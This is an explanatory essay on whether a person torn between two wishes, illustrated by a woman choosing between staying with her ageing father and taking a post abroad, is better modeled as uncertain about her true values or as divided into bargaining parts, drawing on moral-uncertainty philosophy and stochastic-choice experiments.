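# Modeling inner value conflict as uncertainty or as bargaining among parts

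## Being of two minds, and two ways to model it

A person has an inner value conflict when she wants two things for their own sake, cannot have both, and stays torn after thinking it over. In an invented example, the post-abroad case, a woman wants to stay with her ageing father but also wants to take a post abroad that she has worked towards for years. She can stay, go, or go for part of each year. After months of thought, she still wants both.

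Each of these wants is a "wish", meaning something she wants for its own sake. The options score as follows, from 0 to 10, when judged by one wish at a time.

| | Stay | Go | Part of each year | Credence or weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to stay | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Wish to go | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0.4 |

The pattern of scores comes from *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), with the numbers multiplied by ten. A score of 7 means that, if only the wish to stay counted, she would find the part-year arrangement as attractive as a lottery with a 70% chance of staying all year and a 30% chance of leaving altogether. The same goes for the other row, with staying and leaving swapped. The numbers in the last column mean different things on the two models.

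### The two models

Someone who has to act for her (an adviser, a brother with power of attorney) can look at the conflict in two ways.

Under the uncertainty model, one of the two wishes expresses her true values, and nobody yet knows which. Her true values are what she would turn out to want if the question had a settled answer, and the model assumes that it has one. The helper's question is which of the two she really wants, so it makes sense to ask her, wait for a sign, or hedge by choosing an option that does tolerably well either way.

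Under the bargaining model, both wishes are hers and she is not about to lose either. The helper treats each wish as a part, as if it had interests of its own, and treats the conflict as a lasting division between the parts. The helper then asks what terms both sides could accept. Learning more about her may improve the terms, but it will not show that one side should have been excluded. The model does not require believing that there are little people inside her head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, whose bargainers are moral theories, call the talk of bargaining "only metaphorical".

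Each model has some support in how philosophers describe being torn. Harry Frankfurt, who wrote the best-known account, held that there is "no univocal answer" to what a person really wants when she identifies with two opposed desires. If he is right about the woman in the example, the helper with the first question is looking for an answer that doesn't exist. Frankfurt thought this was a bad condition to be in. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett disagree that it is bad. They argue that someone who both wants and does not want a child, with good reasons on each side, may be seeing her situation correctly.

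*Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses one term for cases that fit each model. The first kind is not knowing how to describe values one already has. The second is not knowing whether one would revise them after learning more. Both assume there is an answer that the person doesn't yet know, so they belong with the uncertainty model. The third is a clash between value systems, which the essay describes as a power struggle between parts of the mind. One reader replied that this kind would be better called "mere internal conflict", which seems fair, since it is hard to say what the person is uncertain of.

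### Credence, weight, expected value and common scale

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. On the uncertainty model, the 0.6 in the table means the helper thinks there is a 60% chance that the wish to stay expresses her true values. The two credences add up to 1 because, in this simple version, exactly one of the wishes is the true one. Evidence should change them. If she lets slip that she applied for the post mainly because a colleague dared her to, the 0.4 should fall.

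In the bargaining model, a weight is a share of influence. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, applies the model to moral theories. An agent represents each theory, receives a share of the person's resources, and bargains with it. A weight of 0.6 is like a 60% shareholding in a company. It determines how much the holder counts in a decision, not whether the holder is right. Plant sets the shares by credence, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do with their weights. A helper dealing with wishes may do the same, but needs a reason for it, since the bargaining model does not treat either wish as a hypothesis that might be false.

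Expected value is the standard way of choosing when one doesn't know which of several hypotheses is true. An option's expected value is the sum of its values under each hypothesis, each multiplied by the credence in that hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a perfect cure is worth 100, partial relief 90, and death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. The doctor should prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best of the three. This is hedging in its simplest form, and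 it shows why "do whatever is most likely to be best" is a poor rule when the stakes are lopsided.

The doctor's sums work because all three numbers measure how the patient fares. The scores in the post-abroad table are more like marks out of ten from two teachers, one of whom may be much harsher. A 10 in the first row marks the option that best satisfies the wish to stay, and a 10 in the second row does the same for the other wish, but the table doesn't show whether losing those years with her father is a bigger loss than losing the post. Adding points from the two rows requires a common scale, which is a unit for comparing the stakes of different wishes.

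Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with rival theories, and the *Encyclopedia* counts it among the central problems of the field. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the distance between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory. Scoring each wish from 0 to 10 and then reading both rows in the same unit amounts to Lockhart's proposal. Its known defect is that the best option gets the top score however small the matter. A weekend trip abroad could get a 10 from the wish to go, just as the whole post does now. How much one wish counts against the other therefore changes from one choice to the next, and Andrew Sepielli has pointed out that, with moral theories, a run of such choices can leave the chooser worse off by every theory's standards. For a single large decision, the convention is probably harmless enough to start from, as long as the helper remembers that it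 is an assumption about her.

### Two conditions that look similar

Not knowing the facts can feel much like being torn. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt begin with a walker who knows she wants to stay dry and carry little, but doesn't know whether to pack waterproofs because she doesn't know whether it will rain. The woman in the example may likewise not know how long the contract runs, whether she could afford to fly home every month, or how fast her father's health is failing. Some facts of this kind could solve the problem. If the employer would let her work from her father's town, she could have the job and be near him.

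Compare a case from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*. Someone has £20, enough for a pleasant restaurant meal or for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts and still doesn't know what she ought to do, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. So a helper can imagine the factual gaps filled in and see what trouble is left over. The two models are for what is left over, and the scores in the table take the facts as known. (The separation is not perfectly clean, since a new fact can change what a person wants as well as how she might get it.)

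Weakness of will can also be mistaken for being of two minds. Feldman and Hazlett describe a recovering addict who wants the drug but judges that it would be best not to take it. His desires conflict, but he has taken a side. The woman would be in a similar position if she had decided to go but could not bring herself to sign the contract because every phone call with her father undid her resolve. She would need help keeping to her decision, which neither model provides.

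The line is less sharp than it sounds. Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, describes an engaged man with a young child who comes to feel called to the priesthood. He decides for his family and takes steps to keep himself to that decision, but he still feels drawn to the Church whenever he drives past a church. Swindell considers him both torn and tempted even after the decision, and says he would be weak-willed if he ran off to become a priest. Feldman and Hazlett likewise hold that a person can flip a coin, act on the result, and remain as divided as before. A helper therefore can't conclude from a signed contract that the conflict is over.

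### From moral theories to wishes

Most of the formal tools for both models come from work on moral uncertainty, the study of how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. In the expected-value approach, one assigns each theory a credence, scores the options under each theory, and chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted total. This approach applies to inner conflict with little change. Nick Bostrom and others suggested instead that a person should treat the theories as delegates to a parliament, who bargain and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made the bargaining part of that suggestion precise. In the post-abroad case, wishes take the place of theories, and at least two things change.

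One difference is that moral theories, unlike wishes, can be true or false. If two theories contradict each other, at most one of them is true, so it is natural to say "we don't know which." Feldman and Hazlett explain that two opposed beliefs are never both correct, because nothing is both true and false. Two opposed desires can both be fitting, however, because the same thing can be good in one respect and bad in another. It really would be good for the woman to be with her father, and it really would be good for her to go. A defender of the uncertainty model can use Feldman and Hazlett's own argument to reply that staying and going can't both be best, even if both are good. The credence of 0.6 could then be about which is best for her overall. This reply works only where there is a fact about which is best. On Feldman and Hazlett's view, there sometimes seems to be no such fact, and sometimes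 there may be one that nobody could reasonably be expected to find out. The uncertainty model fits the second situation. A helper who applies the model to wishes therefore has to take responsibility for the additional assumption that a right answer exists.

The other change concerns how much information a wish carries. A moral belief varies in how sure the person is of it and, separately, in how much is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and colleagues use this against the view that moral judgements are just desires, since a desire's single strength can't represent both quantities. In *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, a review of a paper by Michael Smith, Lenman (2003) describes a third quantity, which is how stable the person's confidence is when new information comes in.

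The argument comes from the theory of moral judgement, but it also applies to filling in a table like the one above. The woman might be quite sure that she wants the post but want it only moderately. She might be unsure whether she truly wants to stay, although if she does, it matters to her more than anything. If the helper only asks "how strongly do you want each?", she will give one answer per wish, and the helper may be tempted to use it for both the scores and the last column. The uncertainty model can separate the two, because its weights are credences, or degrees of belief, in a claim about her, such as "staying is what she truly wants". The bargaining model has no such belief, so its weights have to come from somewhere else.

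### A model is not yet a rule

To pick an option, the helper needs a decision rule as well as a model. The usual rule is to maximise expected value for the uncertainty model and to use the Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, for the bargaining model. The Nash solution starts from a fallback, which is what each part gets if the parts reach no deal. For each option, the helper raises each part's gain over the fallback to the power of that part's weight, then multiplies the results together. The solution is the option with the largest product.

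These pairings are customary, but people don't always follow them. A helper can accept the uncertainty model but reject expected value, for instance by acting only on the hypothesis with the highest credence, a rule called "My Favourite Theory" in the moral-uncertainty literature. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash solution to a person they stipulate is uncertain, and they note in a footnote that the option with the highest weighted total can also count as a solution to a bargaining problem. There is no agreement on which rule is better, even for moral theories. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of expected value, but in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the comparison an open question.

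So when a recommendation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the model of the person or in the calculation, and changing one doesn't change the other. The model matters even when the calculation is the same. Two helpers could both add up weighted scores and arrive at the same option, yet treat the woman differently a month later. The helper who read 0.6 as a credence has a reason to keep asking her what she wants, while the one who read it as a bargaining weight has an agreement to keep.

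## Finding out whether a person is unsure or divided

The woman can't simply tell a helper whether she is unsure or divided, because she would say "I'm torn" in either case. Brunning's *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (2015) discusses Patricia Marino's idea that ordinary and intractable conflicts feel the same from the inside. A commenter on *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* made the similar point that someone may feel deeply conflicted when more information would settle the matter, or may feel that she only lacks the right words for her values when she is at odds with herself.

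The helper therefore has to ask less direct questions, though none of the answers is conclusive. The first is whether any further fact or argument would settle the matter, because if one does, there is nothing left to model. The second is whether, after the person chooses, the wish she didn't act on fades or leaves her with regret. The third is whether she disowns one of the wishes or stands behind both.

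### Would any further fact or argument settle it?

The helper can ask her what she would have to learn to stop being torn. If she can name something, such as whether her father would accept a paid carer, the next step is to find out. If she says nothing she could learn would help, that is some evidence that she is divided.

Kaj Sotala's *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* distinguishes descriptive, epistemic and intrinsic uncertainty. Someone with descriptive uncertainty lacks a good description of her values, and someone with epistemic uncertainty lacks knowledge that would change them. Intrinsic uncertainty is a power struggle between parts of the mind, and the person may be unable to imagine any fact that would settle it. Sotala thinks it ends only when the balance of power shifts, either because an argument persuades most of the parts or because the person changes herself so that one side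 loses its influence. He calls the scheme preliminary and expects real cases to be mixtures.

Suppose a friend tells the woman, "You don't want the job, you want them to have picked you." If she sees at once that this is right, her uncertainty was descriptive. If she spends a trial month abroad and finds that she cares much less about the work than she had thought, her uncertainty was epistemic. If she still has both wishes after the friend's remark and the trial month, the conflict begins to look intrinsic.

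It only begins to, because she may not yet have met the consideration that would settle it. The reader who preferred the name "mere internal conflict" also suggested "not finished computing". Sotala objected that this second name implies the conflict will eventually resolve, whereas some conflicts might last unless the person cuts away part of her own mind. Another commenter defended the name with an argument from the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of how brains reach decisions. In this model, a mind adds up noisy evidence and acts when the total gets high or low enough. The economists Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, write it as follows:

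X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(p) − u(q)) + ε(t)

X is the running total, u(p) and u(q) are the values of options p and q, α is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the difference between them, and ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The person chooses p when X rises above a threshold b, and q when it falls below −b. Even if the options are equal in value, the noise will eventually push X across a threshold with probability 1. The commenter concluded that a perfect and permanent balance practically never happens, and that subtle conflicts take longer to resolve.

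With thresholds at 10 and −10 and no lean either way, the standard formulas for a continuous version of the model give an average of 100 steps to a decision, and each option wins half the time. With a slight lean of 0.05 per step towards staying, the average is about 92 steps and staying wins 73% of the time. With a lean of 0.5, the average is about 20 steps and staying wins almost every time. So a decision that comes after long wavering is a poor guide to which option she valued more. If there was no lean at all, the outcome was random, and a helper who waited for her decision has learnt nothing about her true values.

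Sotala's own answer was that the model seems to predict only that a person will eventually act, and she may still be conflicted afterward about whether it was right. He himself, for example, worked on preventing human extinction but also had strong intuitions that reducing suffering matters most, and he expected to feel guilty whichever he worked on. He admitted that he was young and relying on introspection, and said he would change his mind if there were theoretical reasons to expect a resolution. His answer meets the drift-diffusion argument, because nothing in the equation represents how the person feels after X crosses the threshold, but it doesn't establish that any particular conflict is permanent.

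More argument can also leave people less clear. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports an experiment on bets about coloured balls drawn from urns, in which subjects watched two videos about the choice. In the versions without a coin flip, 27 of 162 subjects (17%) said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 6 of 202 (3%) in the versions with one. Such bets differ greatly from a conflict between a father and a career, but a helper who keeps offering arguments should watch for the same effect.

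### Reflection that could end in different places

Even if an argument does settle the matter, it may not have uncovered true values that the woman had all along. Brian Tomasik gives reasons to doubt that it would in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), which discusses attempts to "idealise" someone's moral views by working out what she would think if she knew more and had reflected better.

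Tomasik argues that there is no unique way to work out what a person would want on reflection. He compares asking what we really want to asking which way a leaf on the pavement really wants to blow. Every experience changes the brain a little, so somebody has to decide which changes count as reflection. Reading philosophy presumably counts and brain damage presumably doesn't, but a poignant piece of music or a sermon is harder to classify. The order of the material may matter too, since people can give extra weight to what they hear first or last. One might choose a procedure by asking which one the person would favour on reflection, but answering that takes another procedure, and so on. Reflection may well arrive at a stable view, but Tomasik thinks there are many stable views it could arrive at, and that someone who studied biology would probably reach a different one from someone who studied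 philosophy.

The leaf comparison goes too far, because the woman can say that a sermon moved her and that it shouldn't have, while a leaf can't reject a gust of wind. Tomasik also suggests trying many starting points and methods to see which end states are common. This is more promising for one decision than for a whole moral outlook. The helper could begin with the case for going in one conversation and with the case for staying in another some weeks later, and encourage her to talk to friends who disagree. If she favours staying every time, it doesn't matter for this decision that her other values might have ended up anywhere.

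If different reasonable routes lead her to different answers, the idea of true values is hard to apply to this choice. Suppose there are ten fair ways of thinking it through, and six end in staying and four in going. No fact makes one of the ten authoritative, so a credence of 0.6 that she now truly wants to stay has nothing to be right or wrong about. The 0.6 could be a forecast of where she will happen to end up, or it could describe how her possible later selves divide, in which case it looks much more like a weight than a credence. The helper can still multiply scores by 0.6 and 0.4, but can no longer justify asking her again on the ground that her next answer will be closer to the truth. Tomasik's argument therefore leaves the uncertainty model usable only if the reasonable routes agree about the choice at hand.

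### What becomes of the losing wish

Bernard Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", collected in *Problems of the Self*, gives the best-known reason for looking at what happens after a choice. Williams compares conflicting desires with conflicting beliefs, which look alike at first. A man may believe that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and also that this person is a Conservative. The two beliefs don't contradict each other, but they can't both be true, because no Conservative became a minister then. Similarly, a thirsty man in a comfortable chair wants a drink and wants to stay seated, and his desires conflict only because the drinks are somewhere else. Williams thinks most conflicts of desire are like this one, arising from facts about the world and not from logic.

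The woman's conflict has the same structure, since the right post in her father's town would satisfy both wishes. It would be different if she also wanted to get away from him, because she couldn't be both near him and away from him. Even then, Williams points out, one can often imagine removing the cause of the aversion. Perhaps she would happily live nearby if he stopped criticising her. This is worth asking about early, because it may turn up an option missing from the table.

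Williams then describes two ways in which conflicts of desire differ from conflicts of belief. When someone discovers that two of his beliefs can't both be true, at least one of them tends to weaken, because to believe something is to believe that it is true. Discovering that two desires can't both be satisfied has no such effect. If the employer tells the woman that she must live abroad all year, she has no reason to want the post or her father's company any less. The second difference appears after the person has decided. Someone who decides that a belief is false no longer holds it, except in odd cases in which he says he can't help believing it, but a rejected desire can return as a desire for something similar or, when there is no substitute and the chance has gone, as regret for what the person missed.

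If the woman goes abroad, the helper can watch what happens to her wish to stay. If the wish rested on a mistake about herself, it should fade much as an abandoned belief does. If it was a wish in its own right, it will probably come back as homesickness, a sudden interest in jobs near home, or regret. But the helper usually needs the answer before she has chosen, and so has to look at her earlier choices. For example, the helper can check whether she still talks about a post she turned down some years ago.

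Regret is weaker evidence that a person is divided than it looks. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why a person should feel regret over a reason that lost. The objection is about whether regret is called for in moral conflict, not whether people feel it. But it leaves open that a person's regret may come from temperament rather than from any claim the losing wish still has.

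Regret also fits the uncertainty model. If she stays because of a 0.6 credence, she still thinks there is a 40% chance that she has given up what she truly wanted, which would make anyone uneasy. So the helper should ask what she regrets. "I think I chose wrongly" suggests doubt, while "I'd do the same again, and I still miss it" suggests division, since she no longer has a doubt that could explain the feeling. A defender of the uncertainty model can reply that she misses something that was good but not the best thing for her.

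The details of a person's regret can be much stronger evidence than regret alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the helper thinks a person is equally likely to be unsure or divided, and expects to find some regret in 80% of divided people and 60% of unsure people. Finding regret then raises the probability that she is divided from 50% to only 57% (0.40 ÷ 0.70). Now suppose that 50% of divided people, but only 10% of unsure people, would say they'd choose the same again and still miss what they gave up. Hearing this would raise the probability from 50% to 83% (0.25 ÷ 0.30).

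Fading can also mislead. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people who choose between two similarly attractive options tend to like the chosen one more afterwards and the rejected one less. If a wish seems to have gone, she may have talked herself out of it because it is unpleasant to keep wanting what she has refused.

The conflict may also be dormant. The evidence for this comes from psychologists, who use "ambivalence" more loosely than philosophers do, for any mixture of positive and negative evaluations of the same thing. They distinguish potential ambivalence, which is having such a mixture, from felt ambivalence, which is noticing it and feeling torn. *The experience of recurring ambivalence and its relation to effortful problem-focused coping* (Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld, 2026) cites a large study that repeatedly questioned people during their everyday lives. Their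 potential ambivalence about a topic was dormant at first, and they felt torn only when they had to make a conflicted decision. If the woman is like them, a few quiet months after her choice are weak evidence that she isn't divided. Better evidence may come when her contract is up for renewal.

In the first of three studies (1,672 participants in all), Pauer and colleagues asked 496 people in the UK to name a topic about which they had strong but mixed feelings. The topics ranged from family members to horror films and meat production. Participants rated when they had last felt ambivalent about the topic, when they expected to feel so again, and how often it happened. Recurrence varied a lot between topics but was high on average, and people who reported more of it were more willing to put effort into resolving the conflict. In the third study, the researchers manipulated how much recurrence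 people expected, but the effect they had predicted on how much information people sought was not significant. The first study's ratings are people's own estimates from one sitting, so they don't track anyone over time. They do suggest that conflicts commonly return and that people want to be rid of them, so someone who says "I've made my peace with it" may be expressing a hope that the conflict is over.

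The same study contains a measure a helper could use. Participants first rate how positive they are about a topic while ignoring everything negative (P), then how negative they are while ignoring everything positive (N), both on a scale from 1 to 7. Their potential ambivalence is (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. Two ratings of 6 give 6, while a 6 and a 2 give 0. If the woman rated the move abroad this way, a high score would confirm that she feels strong pulls in both directions, but it wouldn't show whether she is unsure or divided.

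### Does she stand behind both wishes?

A person can have a desire without identifying with it. According to Harry Frankfurt, as Feldman and Hazlett explain in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, a person identifies with a desire when she approves of it, wants it not to die out, and wants it to move her to act. A reluctant smoker wants a cigarette but doesn't identify with that desire. Frankfurt calls her wholehearted, even if she goes on smoking, because the desires she does identify with are consistent. An ambivalent person, by contrast, identifies with both of her conflicting desires.

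Frankfurt reserves "ambivalence" for desires that are opposed by their nature. The woman's wishes conflict only because her father and the post are in different countries, so she isn't ambivalent in his sense unless she also wants to be away from her father. The bargaining model requires only two lasting wishes that she stands behind and can't both satisfy, whatever the reason.

The helper can test whether she endorses a wish by asking if she would be glad to lose it. Suppose a pill would remove her wish to go abroad and change nothing else. If she would take it with relief, she has rejected the wish, so she needs help resisting it and there is little reason to bargain on its behalf. If she would refuse to have either wish removed, the bargaining model probably fits.

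Frankfurt held that division of this kind keeps a person from settling on any coherent course, or from tolerating one. He called ambivalence "a disease of the will" and thought the cure was to become clear about which side one is on. He granted that being drawn in several directions is sometimes reasonable, but said it is never desirable for its own sake. If he is right, a helper who arranges terms between her wishes leaves her divided, when she would do better to resolve the division.

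Feldman and Hazlett reply with the case of Sergio, who has been dating David for a few months. They cook, hike and go dancing together, but David groans whenever Sergio wants to talk about ideas. Part of Sergio wants to continue and part of him wants to break it off. If David is his only prospect, Sergio would be miserable alone, and wholeheartedness would mean leaving, then he is better off ambivalent. Romantic ambivalence is common, so the case can't be dismissed as a rare exception. A defender of Frankfurt could answer that the comparison leaves out a third possibility, in which Sergio commits fully to David. That might be best of all, but it may not be open to him, and telling him to aim for it could lead him to lose the relationship he has.

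Brunning questions whether ambivalence itself does the harm. He develops David Velleman's suggestion that the harm usually comes from how a person responds to her ambivalence, for instance by fighting it. He also thinks that ambivalence can be part of who someone is, so that losing it would be tragic. But he grants Frankfurt that one kind, which he calls obstructive ambivalence, is harmful. It reflects a distortion in the person's ability to be motivated by her desires and to decide based on them. It leaves her dissatisfied, and deliberation doesn't readily remove it. If the woman can't settle on anything in any area of her life, neither model of this one choice will help her much.

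The answers to this question can mislead in both directions. She might disown the wish to go out of shame, because her family has always told her that ambition is selfish, when the wish could be as much hers as the other. Or she might stand behind both wishes because each is for something good, while there is still a fact about which is best for her. A helper also shouldn't read much into her saying "I don't know what I want". Even Frankfurt wrote that an ambivalent person "does not know what he really wants", and Feldman and Hazlett call the phrase misleading because, on his own view, there is nothing for the person to know.

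"Part of me wants to go" is just as unclear. Feldman and Hazlett list four things that such talk might mean in Sergio's case, and each calls for something different from the woman's helper:

- She wants to go at some times and not at others. This is a reversal over time, which calls for a deal between her present and future selves.
- She wants to go in one respect and not in another, say for the work but not for the distance. This fits the bargaining model, unless one respect turns out not to matter to her.
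- It is indeterminate whether she wants to go, in which case the helper may need to hold back from acting.
- She wants to go, but only mildly. Then there may be one weak wish and no serious conflict.

### Asking the same question again

The helper can also watch what she does. Suppose she says "stay" on Monday and "go" on Thursday. She seems not to have made up her mind. Economists call such inconsistency stochastic choice and have three main explanations for it. People may have preferences that fluctuate, they may have stable preferences but make mistakes, or they may want to give different answers.

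Agranov and Ortoleva (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2017) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. In January 2013, 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, made repeated choices between paired lotteries. In the first part, they answered each of ten questions four times, with other questions in between, and nobody told them that questions would repeat. On one of the four occasions, they could pay a token (five cents) to have a computer flip a coin for them. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, this time knowing about the repetition. The computer picked one round at random to pay out, so students could not build up a portfolio of winnings by varying their choices.

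When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repetitions came in a row, 71% still did, and 29% paid for the coin at least once. Nearly all of this happened on the hard questions, where neither option was clearly better. One offered a choice between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and a safer lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. When hard questions were repeated in a row, students took a median of 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for the next ones, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they weren't rethinking their choice each time. Of the 52 students who had varied their answers when the repetitions came in a row and whose explanations the coders agreed on, 41 (79%) said they had done it on purpose and 6 said they had changed their minds.

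The researchers conclude that most of the students wanted to vary their answers. When a question was repeated, 61% of the students varied their answers both when the repetitions were far apart and when they came in a row. Another 23% did so only when the repetitions were far apart, as the rival explanations predict. The researchers assume that preferences don't fluctuate between identical questions seconds apart, and that someone who gathers no new evidence won't reach a new verdict. They acknowledge that their argument depends on these assumptions, and that preferences which do fluctuate within seconds would also fit the data.

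Shorter experiments gave similar results. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one hard question three times for ten times the money, half of them varied their answers. Among 47 students choosing between payments now and in two weeks, 34% did. In the version closest to the woman's situation, 57 students chose between $13 for each person in their group of three and a split of $17 for themselves, $27 for one other person and $1 for the third. Of these students, 42% gave different answers to the same question.

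To explain why someone might want a coin flip, Agranov and Ortoleva use a model in which a person has several utility functions at once and values each option by whichever function rates it lowest. In the post-abroad table, staying scores 10 on one wish and 0 on the other, and going scores the reverse, so each has a lowest score of 0. A fair coin scores 5 on both wishes, so it beats both options. This comparison assumes that the wishes share a common scale, whereas in the experiment the model converts everything into money before comparing. Someone who maximises expected value with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give staying 6, the coin 5 and going 4, and would never pay for the coin.

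The model of the students is compatible with both models of the woman. Its several utility functions can be read as rival hypotheses about what a student truly values, which makes the coin a cautious person's hedge, or as parts that each refuse to end up with nothing. Agranov and Ortoleva's own descriptions of the students' explanations show how easy it is to slide between these readings. The 2015 version lists hedging and diversification as the typical reasons, while *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) summarises the same questionnaire as mostly answers about not being sure what to choose.

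Their overview also covers experiments by other researchers. When Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker offered people a free coin flip, 53% took it. The same team found that 14% of applicants to German universities submitted contradictory rankings on the same day to a system that would use only one of them, picked at random. When Permana labelled a random draw "I am not sure what to choose", people took it less than 10% of the time. Perhaps people who like a mixture don't think of themselves as unsure, or don't like to say they are. In another experiment, about a third of participants chose to randomise between €7.50 for themselves and €5 each for themselves and another person, but only 6% did when both options were goods for themselves.

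Two results in the overview should make a helper careful about treating a coin flip as a sign of inner conflict. Some people randomise in every kind of task and others never do, so the woman's liking for a coin may reflect her habits more than this choice. Early results also suggest that people who like to randomise over gains dislike it when they stand to lose, as the woman does whatever she chooses.

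### Unable to compare, or just inconsistent?

People who can rank all their options and who maximise expected utility never strictly prefer a coin flip. So people who do prefer one either rank options by some other rule or have no ranking for some pairs. Economists call the second case incomplete preferences. It matters to the helper because a person who can't compare staying with going would remain torn no matter how much she knew about each.

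One sign that a person is divided is that small improvements to one option don't settle the choice. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview describes an experiment in which people could choose a sure amount of money, choose a lottery that paid $20 or nothing with equal chances, or randomise between the two. On average they wanted to randomise for every sure amount from $5.30 to $12. Someone who was simply close to indifferent at $9 should have taken the money at $10. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) reports that most people randomised in most of the questions. A helper can try something similar by asking the person to imagine the salary a fifth higher, or her father's house an hour nearer to the airport. If no modest change makes a difference, the two options probably aren't close in value on a single scale.

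But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran an experiment to separate the explanations for mixing, and found that stochastic choice accounts for most of it. A real preference for mixtures and an inability to compare the options together explained only a small share. This is hard to reconcile with the 79% who told Agranov and Ortoleva's coders that they had varied their answers deliberately. People may give tidy explanations for choices they made without much thought, or the two designs may bring out different behaviour. For now, a helper shouldn't treat a wish to randomise as good evidence of incomplete preferences.

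### Findings that both models can explain

Much of the evidence that seems to favour one model turns out to be available to the other.

| Finding | If she is unsure | If she is divided |
|---|---|---|
| She takes months to decide | She is still gathering evidence about herself | Neither part will give way |
| She gives different answers to the same question | Her best guess is changing, or she is hedging | Each part gets a turn |
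| She would pay for a coin flip | A cautious hedge, though not one that maximises expected value | Terms that give each part a chance |
| The conflict returns at the next decision | She never answered the question | Both parts are still there |
| She regrets the choice | She fears she chose wrongly | One part lost something it wanted |

A few observations roughly separate the models. If one discovery ends a person's conflict, and she gives the same answer however the helper orders the arguments, she was probably unsure. If she would choose the same way again, still misses what she gave up, and would refuse to have either wish removed, she is probably divided. Many people will fall in between, for instance because they are unsure about one wish but would never give up another. In that case, it is worth working out what each model recommends before trying harder to choose between them, because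 both may lead to the same option.

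## Acting on the uncertainty model: credences, expected value and asking

A helper who thinks the woman is unsure, or who wants to see what would follow if she were, can work through the choice like this:

1. List the hypotheses about what she truly values.
2. Give each hypothesis a credence.
3. Put the scores under the different hypotheses on a common scale.
4. Work out the expected value of each option.
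5. Work out how much better she could expect to do if she answered a question first, and what asking would cost.
6. Ask, if the answer is worth more than it costs. If not, choose the option with the highest expected value.

The moral-uncertainty literature calls the rule in the fourth step "maximising expected choiceworthiness", where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule in this form only for a chooser who has definite credences and a common scale. Most of the difficulty is in getting those two things.

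In the post-abroad case, the two hypotheses have credences of 0.6 for staying and 0.4 for going. The table gives the expected values on two scales. On the first, points from both wishes count equally, and on the second, each point from the wish to stay counts four times as much.

| | Stay | Go | Part of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scales | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7 |
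| Staying counts four times as much | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 7 = 19.6 |

On equal scales, the part-year arrangement has the highest expected value. Compared with staying, it loses 3 points if she truly wants to stay and gains 7 if she truly wants to go, which gives an expected loss of 1.8 and an expected gain of 2.8. If staying counts four times as much, the possible loss grows from 3 points to 12 and the expected loss to 7.2, more than the expected gain, so the helper should recommend staying.

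The same comparison works for any numbers. Let p be the credence in staying, and let a point from the wish to stay count k times as much as a point from the wish to go. Staying beats the part-year arrangement when 10pk > 7pk + 7(1 − p), which simplifies to

k × p/(1 − p) > 7/3.

Going beats the part-year arrangement when the left-hand side is below 3/7, and the part-year arrangement is best between the two thresholds. With a credence of 0.6 and equal scales, the left-hand side is 1.5. Only the product of the odds and the stakes matters, so doubling either has the same effect, and a helper who misjudges either by a factor of two makes an equally large mistake.

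### Where the credences come from

The helper can reach a credence by starting with even odds and adjusting them for evidence. Suppose the woman has twice come home early from long stays abroad. If the helper thinks this record is one and a half times as likely in someone who truly wants to stay as in someone who truly wants to go, the odds become 1.5 to 1, or a credence of 0.6 that she truly wants to stay.

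The helper will probably be overconfident. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can check a credence about a person's true values against the truth, but MacAskill and colleagues suggest using changes of mind to test confidence in moral beliefs. If someone is 99% confident in a moral theory and abandons it within a year, 99% was probably too high. Similarly, the helper could look at how often the woman has been sure of what she wanted and then reversed herself. This is only a rough guide, since what she wanted may have changed and she may have been right both times.

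Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, adds other grounds for modesty about moral beliefs, including disagreement among thoughtful people. Disagreement applies only partly to uncertainty about what one wants. If many people reject a moral theory, that is some evidence against it, but if many people would rather live near their parents, that is little evidence of what the woman wants. Her sister's or an old friend's view of what she wants is much better evidence.

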